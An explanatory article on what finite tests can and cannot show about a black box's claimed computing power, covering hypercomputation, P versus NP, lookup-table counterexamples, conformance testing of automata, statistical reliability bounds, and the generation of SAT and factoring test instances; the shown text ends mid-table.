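# Testing the claimed computing power of a black box from its inputs and outputs

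## What it means to test a black box's computing power

Black-box testing of computing power means trying to find out what a device can compute by giving it inputs and recording its outputs and the time it takes, without looking inside. A buyer faces this task when a vendor sells a solver and keeps the code secret. In 1958 the logician Martin Davis raised a more extreme case. He asked how anyone could rule out that extraterrestrial visitors might some day bring a device that "computes" a non-computable function, one whose values no program can work out for every input, however long it runs. Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil (2007), in *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?*, start from Davis's device and ask how its recipients could confirm or refute the claim that it computes such a function.

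Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, imagines visitors to Earth selling boxes that they say solve the halting problem by correctly reporting whether any given program ever stops. The first box is free, but it accepts only one query an hour and nobody may open it. Scientists test it in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong.

Two days later, on the same mailing list, Finney (2005), in *Re: is induction unformalizable?*, asked how much that clean record would be worth. Suppose there is a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and the aliens have put that method in the box instead of a true halting oracle. If the scientists pose a problem that humans have already solved, success may show only that the box has a good deal more computing power than humanity. If they pose an unsolved problem and check the answer, then the problem had a checkable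 answer, and the lesser box could have found it too. Finney thought the lesser box far easier to believe in than a real oracle. (Finney also remarked that a box which solves everything put to it is probably worth the money, whatever it is.)

### The box as a set of triples

By "black box", theoretical computer scientists usually mean a device they can trust. *Black Boxes, Incorporated* (Mahmoody and Wigderson, 2012) describes a device whose function people understand but whose workings they don't know or choose to ignore. An algorithm sends it x and receives f(x), and nobody doubts that the box computes f. A tester can't assume that, so Leitsch and colleagues define the box only by its behaviour.

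Let X be the set of possible inputs and Y the set of possible outputs. A black box is a set B of triples (x, y, z), where x is an input, y an output and z a natural number giving the computing time. Every x in X must occur in some triple, which means that the box always answers. Two relations come out of B:

- the input-output relation f_B, which contains (x, y) whenever some triple (x, y, z) is in B;
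- the computing time t_B, which contains (x, z) whenever some triple (x, y, z) is in B.

A box that tells even numbers from odd ones might contain (4, yes, 2), (7, no, 2) and (10, yes, 3). Then f_B pairs 10 with "yes" and t_B pairs 10 with 3. A box is deterministic if each input has exactly one output and one time. It is non-deterministic if it answers "no" to 7 today and "yes" tomorrow, or if it always gives the same answer but takes varying amounts of time. The definition does not record the order of questions, so a box rigged to change its answers according to what the tester asked earlier would be classed only as non-deterministic, which understates the problem it poses.

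Ordinary computers fit the definition too. A Turing machine is the standard idealised computer, with a head that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, following a finite table of rules. For every ordinary program, there is a Turing machine that computes the same function. Any Turing machine that halts on every input yields a black box, namely the set of its inputs with their outputs and running times. Leitsch and colleagues call a box a strong hypercomputer if no Turing machine computes its f_B. Davis's device and Dai's halting oracle would both qualify.

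### Faster than any ordinary computer

A weak hypercomputer computes something a Turing machine can also compute, but faster than any Turing machine. "Faster" here means that its running time grows more slowly as the input gets larger. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if there are fixed numbers c and k such that it takes at most c·n^k steps on every input of size n. At a billion steps a second, a program that takes n² steps processes an input of size 100 in ten microseconds. A program that takes 2^n steps runs for 13 days at size 50 and about 40 trillion years at size 100.

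Input size normally means the number of symbols it takes to write the input down. Leitsch and colleagues instead use the largest number in the input. The choice matters because factoring a number N by trial division takes about √N steps, which grows more slowly than N but exponentially in the number of N's digits.

Their example of a weak hypercomputer is a box that solves an EXPTIME-complete problem in polynomial time. EXPTIME is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time, and its hardest members, the complete ones, provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. One of them is deciding who wins from a given position in chess, generalised to boards of any size. But the formal definition requires every Turing machine for the task to exceed every polynomial bound "almost everywhere", meaning on all but finitely many inputs. Generalised chess fails this requirement because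 infinitely many positions have an immediate checkmate, and a machine can look for those first and answer them quickly. EXPTIME-completeness guarantees only the weaker condition that no Turing machine for the task stays within a polynomial bound on *all* inputs.

### Problems that are easy to check

Most boxes that anyone might realistically offer for sale are for problems below EXPTIME. A decision problem is a yes-or-no question with infinitely many instances. "Is this number prime?" is a decision problem, and 91 is an instance with the answer no, since 91 = 7 × 13. The class P contains the decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time.

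SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula has an assignment of true and false to its variables that makes the whole formula true. Take

(x or y) and (not x or y) and (not y or z).

Setting y and z to true satisfies the formula, whatever x is. Adding a fourth clause, "and (not z)", leaves the formula with no solution, because z must then be false, so y must be false, and x would have to be both true and false. A formula with n variables has 2^n possible assignments, but checking any one of them takes a single pass through the formula.

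NP is the class of problems with this property. In Mahmoody and Wigderson's definition, the answer for x is yes if and only if *there is* a string y, of length polynomial in the length of x, that a polynomial-time verifier V accepts, so that V(x, y) = 1. For SAT, y is the satisfying assignment. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, make the same point with Sudoku, since a filled-in grid takes seconds to check. The class coNP contains the same questions with yes and no exchanged. "This formula has no solution" is a coNP statement, and its quantifier is "for all" because it claims that every assignment fails. Nobody knows a general way to write a short proof of such a statement.

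A reduction translates instances of one problem into instances of another, in polynomial time and without changing the answer. For example, the question of whether three colours are enough for a map can be reduced to SAT. Each country gets three variables (red, green, blue) and a clause requiring at least one of them to be true. For each border and each colour, another clause prevents both neighbours from having that colour. Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg all border one another, so three colours are not enough for them, and the resulting formula, with 12 variables and 22 clauses, has no solution. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every problem in NP reduces to it. SAT and three-colouring are both NP-complete. A box that solved SAT in polynomial time would therefore provide a fast way to solve every problem in NP, through reductions.

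This rules out a test that Finney tentatively suggested, the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest tour through a list of cities. Solving it would not distinguish the oracle from the lesser box, because a fast solver for NP could also find the shortest length. The question "is there a tour shorter than L?" is in NP, and the solver could answer it repeatedly for a narrowing range of L. Finney took the problem to lie outside NP because nobody can easily check that a tour is the shortest.

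Games provide harder problems. "White can force a win in two moves" means that *there is* a move for White such that *for all* replies by Black *there is* a winning move. Mahmoody and Wigderson show that if P = NP, an algorithm can remove such quantifiers one at a time, so games with any fixed number of moves also become easy. The method fails when the number of moves grows with the size of the board, because the running time grows too quickly. Those longer games correspond to PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory and no limit on time. PSPACE contains NP, which contains P, but nobody has proved even that P and PSPACE differ.

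### Where P versus NP stands in December 2026

Whether P = NP is still an open question. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a Computational Complexity blog post from 3 December 2026, that he believes P ≠ NP but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine". Basu and Sabin report that most computer scientists also believe P ≠ NP. Some are more optimistic about a proof, and Basu and Sabin quote another theorist, Scott Aaronson, as feeling for the first time that one is not far off.

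Two results from the autumn explain the excitement. In October OpenAI disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which said that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the version of SAT with three variables in each clause, needs time 2^(cn) for some fixed c > 0, where n is the number of variables. The new algorithm takes time roughly 2^(n·log log n/√(log n)). The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n, so the running time is still far from polynomial. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that the algorithm brings nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would still give one for the translated problem, but a smaller speedup can be lost in translation.

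Then, on 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP about computations built only from additions and multiplications. Such computations may be much weaker than ordinary ones, so the result does not imply P ≠ NP, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the October result lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and the November proofs raised it to 96%.

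### Four claims that a seller can make

A seller who says a box "solves SAT" may mean any of several things, and what a finite test can show depends on which one is meant. Below, f(x) is the correct answer for input x, and n is the size of x.

| Claim | With its quantifiers |
|---|---|
| This answer is right | f_B(x₀) = f(x₀), for one named input x₀ |
| All answers are right | for all x, f_B(x) = f(x) |
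| Answers come in polynomial time | there are c and k such that, for all x, t_B(x) ≤ c·n^k |
| No ordinary computer could do it | for all Turing machines M there is an x on which M's output differs from f_B(x) |

Even a claim about a single answer involves quantifiers, because the problem itself contains them. When a box solves SAT, its "satisfiable" answers are much easier to check than its "unsatisfiable" ones. If the box answers that a formula is satisfiable, the tester can ask for the assignment and check it. An answer of "unsatisfiable" is a claim about all 2^n assignments, and the tester has no comparable evidence to ask for.

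One wrong answer refutes the claim that all of a black box's answers are right, provided the tester can recognise it as wrong. No number of right answers can prove the claim, because there are infinitely many possible inputs. Even if the inputs are limited to a size that is easy to solve, there can be too many to test. A 3-SAT formula with ten variables has only 1,024 assignments to try, but ten variables allow 960 different three-variable clauses and therefore 2^960 different formulas, a number with 289 digits.

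A tester can refute a claim about running time only if the seller names the bound. A single late answer refutes "at most 5n² seconds on every input". No finite record of timings can refute "polynomial time", because that claim requires only that some bound of the form cnᵏ holds, and setting c to the longest time observed makes such a bound fit the record. Leitsch and colleagues accordingly say that the tester needs some information about the polynomial, such as its maximum degree. The degree alone is not enough, however, since a large enough c makes a polynomial of any degree fit. The order of the quantifiers also matters, because "for every input there is a polynomial bound" is true of every box that always answers, however slow.

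The claim that no ordinary computer could do what a box does is about all possible machines, so a record of one box's behaviour cannot establish it. For any finite list of answers, some Turing machine reproduces the list by storing it. Davis made a similar argument against hypercomputation in *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation* (2006), where he said that no finite amount of data can distinguish a computable sequence from a non-computable one. The support has to come from mathematics. If a box answers every halting question correctly, it is a strong hypercomputer, because Turing proved in 1936 that no Turing machine can do so. If a box solves generalised chess in polynomial time, it is a weak hypercomputer, because there is a theorem that no ordinary computer can do that. For a box that solves SAT in polynomial time, the theorem needed is P ≠ NP, which has not been proved.

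Dai (2005), in *Re: is induction unformalizable?*, made the same separation in answer to Finney, writing that P versus NP is a purely mathematical problem, while the existence of the box is an empirical matter. New mathematical results can change what a box's performance shows. Until October 2026, many researchers built on a hypothesis under which a box that solved 3-SAT in less than exponential time would have seemed to outrun every ordinary computer. Since then an ordinary algorithm has been known to do it. A tester could also conclude little from a proof of P ≠ NP about a box that had merely done well so far. As Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity, SAT solvers can work well on the instances people care about even if P ≠ NP, and P = NP could be true because of an algorithm too slow for anyone to use.

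## Why no finite set of answers settles what a box computes

Every test of a black box ends with a finite list of questions and answers, and for any such list there is a useless program that would have produced it. If the questions are t₁ to t_k and the correct answers are y₁ to y_k, somebody could write a program that outputs yᵢ on input tᵢ and 42 on any other input. D.W., who set out this argument on Computer Science Stack Exchange, calls the program FooledYou. It is fast and passes all k tests. If the questions are yes-or-no questions, it is wrong on every other input, since 42 is never the right answer to one. A tester who has only the answers and their timing cannot distinguish FooledYou from a box that works.

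The same problem arises even for a task as easy as addition. Suppose a machine adds correctly as long as both numbers are below some N, and prints garbage otherwise. Trying every pair of numbers below 2³² takes 585 years at a billion additions a second, and afterwards N could still be 2³². Dai's alien box for the halting problem has this difficulty too, along with others of its own.

D.W. says the argument applies only when the set of possible inputs is infinite and the tester knows nothing about the form or structure of the algorithm. Every way around the argument therefore involves learning or assuming something about the box that its answers don't reveal.

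### What a wrong answer refutes

Leitsch and colleagues suggest testing a claimed oracle for an undecidable problem, such as halting, on a finite set of instances whose answers have already been proved, some yes and some no. A single wrong answer refutes the claim, unless the seller has said that the box occasionally errs at random. In that case, the tester has to estimate an error rate instead.

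Leitsch and colleagues also consider a box that gets the whole set right in a time that doesn't depend on how complicated the proofs are. They grant that this wouldn't verify the box, but think it would at least indicate something structurally different from a computable proof system. That seems too generous, because FooledYou would do the same by looking up the answers, and a lookup takes no longer when the proof is complicated.

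A wrong answer refutes a claim about what the box does, but it may reveal little about what the box *could* do. The trial version of a commercial solver might refuse formulas with more than 100 variables until the buyer pays, so its failure at 101 variables is no evidence that the solver inside is weak. Someone might also design a box to give wrong answers in order to hide what it can do. To conclude from a box's failures that it can't solve a problem, the tester must also assume that the box was using its full ability. The record of answers can't establish this, because for any list of failures there is a program that contains a perfect solver and prints exactly those failures.

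### Assuming a limit on the box

A finite set of answers can settle what a box computes if the tester knows that the box is one of a finite list of candidates. Rodríguez, Rubio and Rubio (2022), in *Complexity of adaptive testing in scenarios defined extensionally*, give the example of a four-wheeled rover. It must turn if an obstacle is less than a second away and brake if it is more than two seconds away. In between, it may do either, but not both at once. The tester lists 13 possible behaviours, three of them correct, based on these rules and the mistakes the programmers might have made.

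If the list is complete, two tests are then always enough. The tester starts with an obstacle at the middle distance. If the rover does nothing, or brakes and turns together, it is faulty. If it only turns, the tester tries a distant obstacle next, and if it only brakes, a near one. The second response shows whether the rover is faulty. But a rover that behaves properly except in the rain is not on the list and would pass both tests indoors.

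A finite list of test inputs is also enough if the length of the box's program is limited. There are fewer than 2^(s+1) programs of at most s bits, and each wrong one fails on some input, so a test set with one such input per wrong program rules them all out. With s = 100, that set could contain 10³⁰ inputs. There is also no general method for finding these inputs, for the same reason that reading the code can fail to help (see Rice's theorem below).

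Edward Moore's 1956 paper *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* studied what an experimenter can learn about a finite automaton from outside. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states. Each input symbol can change its state and may produce an output, so its response can depend on earlier inputs. Moore proved that for any finite experiment on such a machine, some different machine would have given the same results. He also showed that finite experiments can settle much more if the experimenter knows the maximum number of states the machine could have.

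Moore's work led to conformance testing, in which the tester has a full description of the intended machine (the specification) and asks whether the box behaves identically to it on every input sequence. Lee and Yannakakis explain in *Conformance Testing* that the tester must assume a maximum number of states, because otherwise a test of any length might never reach the "bad" part of the box.

M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, independently worked out how to build a test suite that is complete under such an assumption. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, illustrate the recipe with an automaton that reads strings of a's and b's and accepts those whose second-to-last letter is a. It needs four states, since only the last two letters matter. The tester prepares two sets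 of words:

- words that lead from the start to each state: the empty word, a, aa and ab;
- words that tell any two states apart, because the automaton accepts after one and rejects after the other: the empty word and a.

Each test joins a word from the first set, at most one arbitrary letter, and a word from the second set. The first word takes the box to a state, the letter triggers a transition, and the second word checks where that transition led. This gives 14 distinct words. Any automaton with at most four states that handles these 14 correctly also handles the infinitely many others correctly.

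If the box may have k extra states, the tester puts up to k + 1 arbitrary letters in the middle. In Chow's proof, the endings sort the box's states into at least as many groups as the specification has states. If two states that behave differently still share a group, allowing one more letter before the endings creates at least one new group. So k letters are enough to tell all the states apart, and one more tests the transitions.

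Each extra state multiplies the number of tests by roughly the size of the alphabet, which is two here. For this automaton, the suite for k extra states has 15·2^k − 1 words, which is 29 for one extra state, 15,359 for ten and about 16 million for twenty.

Chow tried the method by hand on three real designs. A process-control module with five states and four inputs needed 48 test sequences, which exposed a subtle error that the usual coverage tests could miss. A graphics command language with seven states needed about 400. In all three cases Chow assumed that the correct version had no more states than the design, and he acknowledged that "human judgment must be used" to arrive at such figures.

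### A combination lock

That judgment can be badly wrong. Suppose a seller offers a box with a lamp and ten keys, one for each digit, and promises that the lamp never lights. This specification has one state. But the box is actually a combination lock that lights the lamp after the right six digits in a row and returns to the start after any wrong digit. It has six states, one for each number of correct digits so far, from zero to five.

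The lamp stays dark, as the seller promised, until someone enters the code. Each press can complete at most one six-digit code, so ruling out all million codes takes at least a million presses, or eleven and a half days at one press a second. A seven-digit lock has one more state, and testing it at the same rate takes nearly four months. A twenty-digit lock has 20 states, which fit into five bits of memory, but testing it would take more than 3,000 years at a billion presses a second.

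Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, doubt that testers can sensibly assume a black box has only a few extra states, because each additional true-or-false variable in a program can double the number of states. They propose assuming instead that every state lies within k inputs of one the tester already knows how to reach. They prove that several standard test suites, including Chow's, also catch every fault under this assumption.

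Trying all million six-digit sequences from the start rules out every faulty machine whose states all lie within five presses of the start, even one with 111,111 states. It still misses the seven-digit lock, which has only seven states, because the faulty state is six presses away.

All real hardware has finite memory, which limits the number of states a box can have. Peleska (2008) accepts this but says the limit is far too large for practical equivalence testing. A single kilobyte of memory allows about 10^2466 states.

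### Testing without end

Suppose instead that the tester never has to stop. E. Mark Gold studied this situation in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). A learner receives data one item at a time and makes a new guess after each. For a black box that computes a function f, the data are f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on, and each guess is a program. The learner identifies f in the limit if, from some point on, it always guesses the same program and that program computes f.

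A learner can eventually settle on a correct program for the box if another program can list all the candidates and every candidate always halts. The learner guesses the first candidate on the list that fits the data so far. Each wrong candidate ahead of the right one eventually makes a false prediction, and the learner discards it. This method works for all functions computable in polynomial time, for example. But the learner can't tell when its guess is right, because even after a billion correct predictions, the next answer may contradict it.

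If the box may compute any computable function, no learning program succeeds on all the possibilities. Leitsch and colleagues cite Gold's work for this conclusion, which can be proved by contradiction. Suppose some learner succeeds on every computable function, and that after a certain number of answers it guesses program p. The data could continue with zeros forever or with ones forever. Program p can't be right about both continuations, so on at least one of them the learner must abandon p after finitely many more answers. We can try longer and longer runs of zeros and of ones until one makes the learner change its guess, add that run to the data, and repeat the process. This produces a computable function on which the learner changes its guess infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption.

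A buyer of a SAT solver has an easier task than Gold's learner, because the buyer only has to decide whether this box is right about SAT. The buyer can start with the verdict "correct", go through all formulas in order, check each answer by brute force, and switch permanently to "faulty" at the first mistake. This procedure always settles on the true verdict eventually. But if the box is correct, the buyer can never confirm it this way, because there are always more formulas to check.

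### Opening the box

Reading the code can help a great deal. Leitsch and colleagues point out that someone who knows an ordinary computer's program can, at least in principle, mathematically verify its behaviour on all inputs. Proving a short adding program correct is a reasonable student exercise. Inspecting the inside of the box may also show how many states it has, a number Chow had to guess.

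Henry Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral thesis that no program can decide any non-trivial semantic property for all programs. *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds* (Chapman and Williams, 2021) calls a property of programs *semantic* if it depends only on the function a program computes, not on how the program is written. A property is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't.

A buyer who can read all of a box's code may still be unable to tell whether it always adds correctly. For any program P, we can write a program Q that takes two numbers x and y and runs P for x + y steps. If P has stopped by then, Q prints a wrong answer, and otherwise it prints x + y. If P stops after N steps, Q adds correctly only when x + y is less than N. If P never stops, Q always adds correctly. So a method for telling from the code whether Q always adds correctly would also solve the halting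 problem, which no program can do.

Rice's theorem concerns programs that accept inputs of any length. A circuit is a network of logic gates with a fixed number n of input bits, so trying all 2^n inputs settles any question about what it computes. The remaining question for circuits is whether reading the design is faster than testing inputs.

In 2001 Boaz Barak and six co-authors conjectured that reading a circuit's design never gives an important advantage. Under this conjecture, now called the Black-Box Hypothesis, if an efficient randomized algorithm can decide a semantic property from a circuit's description, another can decide it from only the circuit's answers and an upper limit on its size.

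*Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues, 2017) gives two properties as examples. Checking whether a circuit gives the same output on all zeros as on all ones takes two questions. Checking whether a circuit with n input bits ever outputs 1 can take about 2^n questions, because there may be just one such input and it could be anywhere. When the circuit's design is available, this second check is the Circuit-SAT problem, which is NP-complete. If P = NP, it can be solved quickly from the design, and the hypothesis is false. A proof of the hypothesis would therefore also prove P ≠ NP, so it is unsurprising that nobody has found one.

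Disproving the main hypothesis looks hard too, though some of the evidence for that has weakened. Assuming that some functions are easy to compute and hard to invert, Barak and his colleagues refuted a variant in which the algorithm only has to work on certain circuits, but they did not refute the main hypothesis. Impagliazzo and colleagues showed that a strong enough counterexample to the main hypothesis would give circuits of less than exponential size for Circuit-SAT.

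In 2017 that counted as a warning, because it would have contradicted a version of the exponential time hypothesis. OpenAI's October 2026 algorithm for 3-SAT has since removed that objection. But the algorithm does not give a similar speedup for Circuit-SAT in general, because the usual translation of a circuit into a 3-SAT formula adds a variable for every gate.

Chapman and Williams made further progress by assuming that whoever reads the design has less computing power. They proved, for instance, that a reader that is itself a circuit of limited size with a fixed number of layers can decide only trivial semantic properties of general circuits. Their method resembles the construction of Q. They place inside the circuit a calculation that the reader is too weak to carry out, and the result determines which of two behaviours the circuit has. They still described the original hypothesis as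 a major open problem.

### Is the lookup table too large to exist?

A practical objection to FooledYou is that its author has to know the questions in advance. A seller who doesn't know them must store an answer to every question the tester might ask, and that table could be impossibly large.

Philosophers have argued about a table of this kind. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to an hour. Each time the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would pass Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. He wanted to show that intelligence is not just a matter of behaviour, and for that the machine only had to be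 logically possible.

Stuart Shieber replies in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) that a machine that looks up its answers in a table is logically possible but that nobody could build it, because the storage it needs grows exponentially with the length of the conversation and soon exceeds what the universe could hold. A tester who assumes only that the box is smaller than the universe can therefore treat a long run of good answers as strong statistical evidence that the box is doing more than looking them up.

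The same reasoning applies to a box for SAT. A table with one answer for each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe would cover only one in 10²⁰⁹ of the 3-SAT formulas with ten variables, so a formula chosen at random will almost certainly not be in it. Shieber's reply therefore rules out the giant table.

Correct answers don't show that a box is correct, even if we assume its program is short, because many incorrect programs are also short. For example, an adding program that fails above N needs only a few more symbols than a correct one, even if N is 10^100.

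Random questions may not expose a short program either. Suppose the tester makes a ten-variable formula by tossing a coin to decide whether to include each of the 960 possible clauses. Each assignment makes 120 of those clauses false, so it satisfies the formula only if all 120 were left out, which has probability 2^−120. There are 1,024 assignments, so the chance that the formula has any solution is below one in 10³³. A one-line program that always answers "unsatisfiable" would therefore pass any practical number of these tests.

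## How test inputs are chosen

Random tests measure how often a box is wrong on inputs from one particular source. They are hard to improve on for that limited purpose, although a useless program can sometimes pass them.

### What a clean run is worth

Suppose the tester generates inputs at random and the box fails on a fraction p of them. A single test passes with probability 1 − p, so m independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^m, which is at most e^(−pm). If p is at least 3/m, this probability is at most e^(−3), just under 5%. After m tests with no failures, the tester can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the box fails on fewer than 3/m of inputs generated this way.

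Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) used it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to warn surgeons who had reported series of keyhole operations with no catastrophic injuries to blood vessels. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series.

The 95% describes the test procedure, not the probability that a box that passed is reliable. A box with a failure rate above 3/m has less than a 5% chance of passing all m tests, but if every box on the market has a failure rate that high, so does every box that passes.

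A million passes put the failure rate below three in a million, but the box could still fail on many inputs. There are 2^300 inputs of 300 bits, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and three in a million of those is about 6 × 10⁸⁴.

Stricter targets soon require an impractical number of runs. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, calculate that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion by sampling takes three billion runs without a failure, or 95 years at one run a second. They reduce the sampling needed by analysing the program's code and sampling only where the analysis can't continue, but someone testing a black box has no code to analyse.

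The tester also has to fix m in advance. If a box fails 2% of the time and the tester restarts the count after every failure, a run of 300 passes will eventually occur, after about 21,000 tests on average. A tester who stops there and applies the rule of three would wrongly put the failure rate below 1%. Ray and Thakkar avoid this by using an interval that stays valid however the tester decides when to stop.

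Independence matters too, because a thousand copies of one formula with the variables renamed are closer to one test than to a thousand. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives the example of the protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which assessors held to a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. If the tests are independent, about 46,000 demands without a failure give 99% confidence that the system meets that target. The paper also derives a more cautious level of confidence for assessors who doubt that their tests are independent.

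### Whose inputs?

The bound holds only for the distribution that the tester sampled. In one of Ray and Thakkar's examples, a safety monitor can fail only on inputs of 50 or more. Only about one in 175 inputs in the tester's distribution is that large, so the fault affects at most 0.6% of them. But a customer whose inputs are all 50 or more might see the monitor fail every time.

Engineers who certify software try to match the tests to its use. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), each test case must be as likely to appear in testing as in real operation. Engineers call the distribution of cases in real operation the operational profile. A company that wants a SAT solver for its staff rotas can approximate this profile by drawing test formulas at random from last year's rotas, provided that next year's are similar.

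A seller who claims that a box solves every instance in polynomial time has not specified a distribution of inputs. Leitsch and colleagues think random generators can't give significant evidence for such a claim, because they reveal only average behaviour.

### Knowing the right answer

The rule of three depends on the tester noticing every failure. In *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if it is impossible, or too difficult in practice, to tell whether its output is right. Such programs are common, since people often write a program because they don't know the answer.

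One way to check the box's outputs is to compare them with those of another program for the same task. This doesn't help if the box is supposed to do what no other program can, and two programs may also make the same mistake. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than if their failures had been independent.

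Wrong answers can go unnoticed without a second program to compare them with. *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (2020) describes this problem for SMT solvers, which extend SAT solving to formulas about numbers, text and other data. An early testing tool generated random formulas but did not determine which of them had solutions. On its own, it could detect crashes, but not an incorrect "unsatisfiable" result for a satisfiable formula.

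Metamorphic testing compares the box's answers to related inputs. T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed it in a 1998 report, now available as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020). A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.1 still knows that it must equal the sine of π − 1.1, so a program that gives different values for the two is wrong about at least one. If a route planner finds a shortest tour of 80 km, it should find one of 160 km after the tester doubles every distance.

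For a SAT solver, the tester can shuffle the clauses or rename the variables, which must leave the answer unchanged. Adding a clause must never change the answer from "unsatisfiable" to "satisfiable". A program that always answers "unsatisfiable" passes all these tests, because they can detect only inconsistencies between answers.

### Planting the solution

The tester can also generate a random solution first and then a random problem to fit it. Dai suggested this in reply to Finney, and mentioned a published way to do it for the travelling salesman problem. To plant a solution in a 3-SAT formula, the tester secretly picks a random assignment, generates random clauses, and keeps only those that the assignment makes true. The tester then knows that the formula is satisfiable, however hard it is to solve.

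But planting can leave traces that make an instance unusually easy. Three variables can form eight clauses, depending on which have "not" in front of them. The planted assignment makes one of these false, so that clause is excluded. In the other seven, 12 of the 21 entries agree with the assignment, so each variable appears in the form that matches its planted value 57% of the time. If a variable appears 1,000 times, choosing its more common form gives the wrong value only about three times in a million. A box could solve formulas with very many clauses this way and be useless on anything else.

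Dimitris Achlioptas, Haixia Jia and Cristopher Moore fixed this in *Hiding Satisfying Assignments* (2004) by also discarding every clause that the opposite assignment, with all the values reversed, makes false. Six of the eight clauses remain, and in these the two forms of each variable are equally common. The resulting formulas were much harder for the solvers they tried.

Planting is also weak because it often tests only "yes" answers. Osamu Watanabe's 1994 framework for generating tests includes only instances with a solution. A box that answered "satisfiable" to every formula would pass unless the tester also asked for a satisfying assignment, and even then the tests would not show how the box handles formulas with no solution.

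The tester can instead make a formula unsatisfiable by planting a contradiction, such as all eight clauses on the same three variables. Any assignment of values to those variables makes one of the clauses false. But a box can easily detect that pattern, and a formula can be unsatisfiable for many other reasons.

*The Complexity of Generating Test Instances* (Karg, Köbler and Schuler, 1999) considers an efficient random generator that produces every formula, each about as often as it occurs under a roughly uniform distribution, and always labels it correctly as satisfiable or not. The paper proves that if such a generator existed, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. The coin tosses that led the generator to output a formula labelled "unsatisfiable" would be a short proof that the formula has no solution, because anyone could rerun the generator with the same tosses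 and see the label. Every unsatisfiable formula would have such a proof, which is what NP = coNP requires. The paper also shows that a generator with a small chance of error on satisfiable formulas would still have consequences that theorists consider unlikely.

### Factoring

Factoring is an exception to this result, because a fast test can tell whether a number is prime. Karg and colleagues' generator tosses a coin. On heads, it draws a random number and keeps it if it is prime, which gives a test whose correct answer is "no smaller factor". On tails, it draws two random numbers and multiplies them if the second is prime, so a factor of the product is known without factoring anything. The tests cover both kinds of answer, and each number's probability of being drawn is within a polynomial factor of its probability under ordinary random sampling.

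Ordinary random sampling is a poor test of a factoring box. A program that tries only the 168 primes below 1,000 finds a factor for about 92% of large random numbers. The hard cases are products of two large primes of similar size, which almost never come up by chance, so a tester has to include them deliberately.

Even then, the primes must not be too close together, because Fermat's method quickly factors a number of any size if its two primes are close enough. The method starts at the number's square root and works upwards, looking for a whole number whose square exceeds the number by a perfect square. For 8,051, the first candidate is 90, and 90² − 8,051 = 49 = 7², so 8,051 = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97.

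The best-known planted instances are the RSA challenge numbers, which the security company RSA began publishing in 1991. Each is the product of two large primes. The company said it generated the primes for its 2001 series on a computer with no network connection and then destroyed the hard drive, so that no record of the answers remained. Anyone can still check an answer by multiplying the two factors.

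From 2020 until September 2026, the largest challenge number that anyone had publicly factored had 829 bits. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), Eric Lu of Cognition then factored an 862-bit number with the AI coding agent Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit one with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors.

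Multiplying the factors together confirms the result, however they were found. But someone who saw only the factors could not tell whether they came from existing software on a lot of hardware, a new algorithm or a quantum computer.

### Random, partition, boundary and adversarial tests

Partition testing, unlike random testing, uses what the tester suspects about the box. The tester divides the inputs into classes that the box should treat alike and tries at least one from each. *Systematic software testing* (Sestoft, 2008) gives the example of a program that finds the smallest and largest numbers in a list. Nine inputs cover the cases Sestoft considers worth testing, such as an empty list, two equal numbers, and three numbers with the smallest in the middle. One faulty program in his notes never lowers its minimum, so it gives the right answer for 35, 36 but the wrong one for 46, 45.

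Joe Duran and Simeon Ntafos found in 1984 that random testing and partition testing, which draws tests from each class of inputs, were almost equally good at finding failures. This surprised many researchers, who had expected partition testing to do better. Hamlet and Taylor (1990) examined why in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*. A small calculation illustrates the main reason. Suppose a box fails on 1% of its inputs and the tester can run 100 tests, either chosen at random or one from each of 100 equally large classes.

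| Choice of tests and location of failures | Chance of finding a failure |
|---|---|
| Random tests, failures anywhere | 63% |
| One test per class, failures spread evenly over all classes | 63% |
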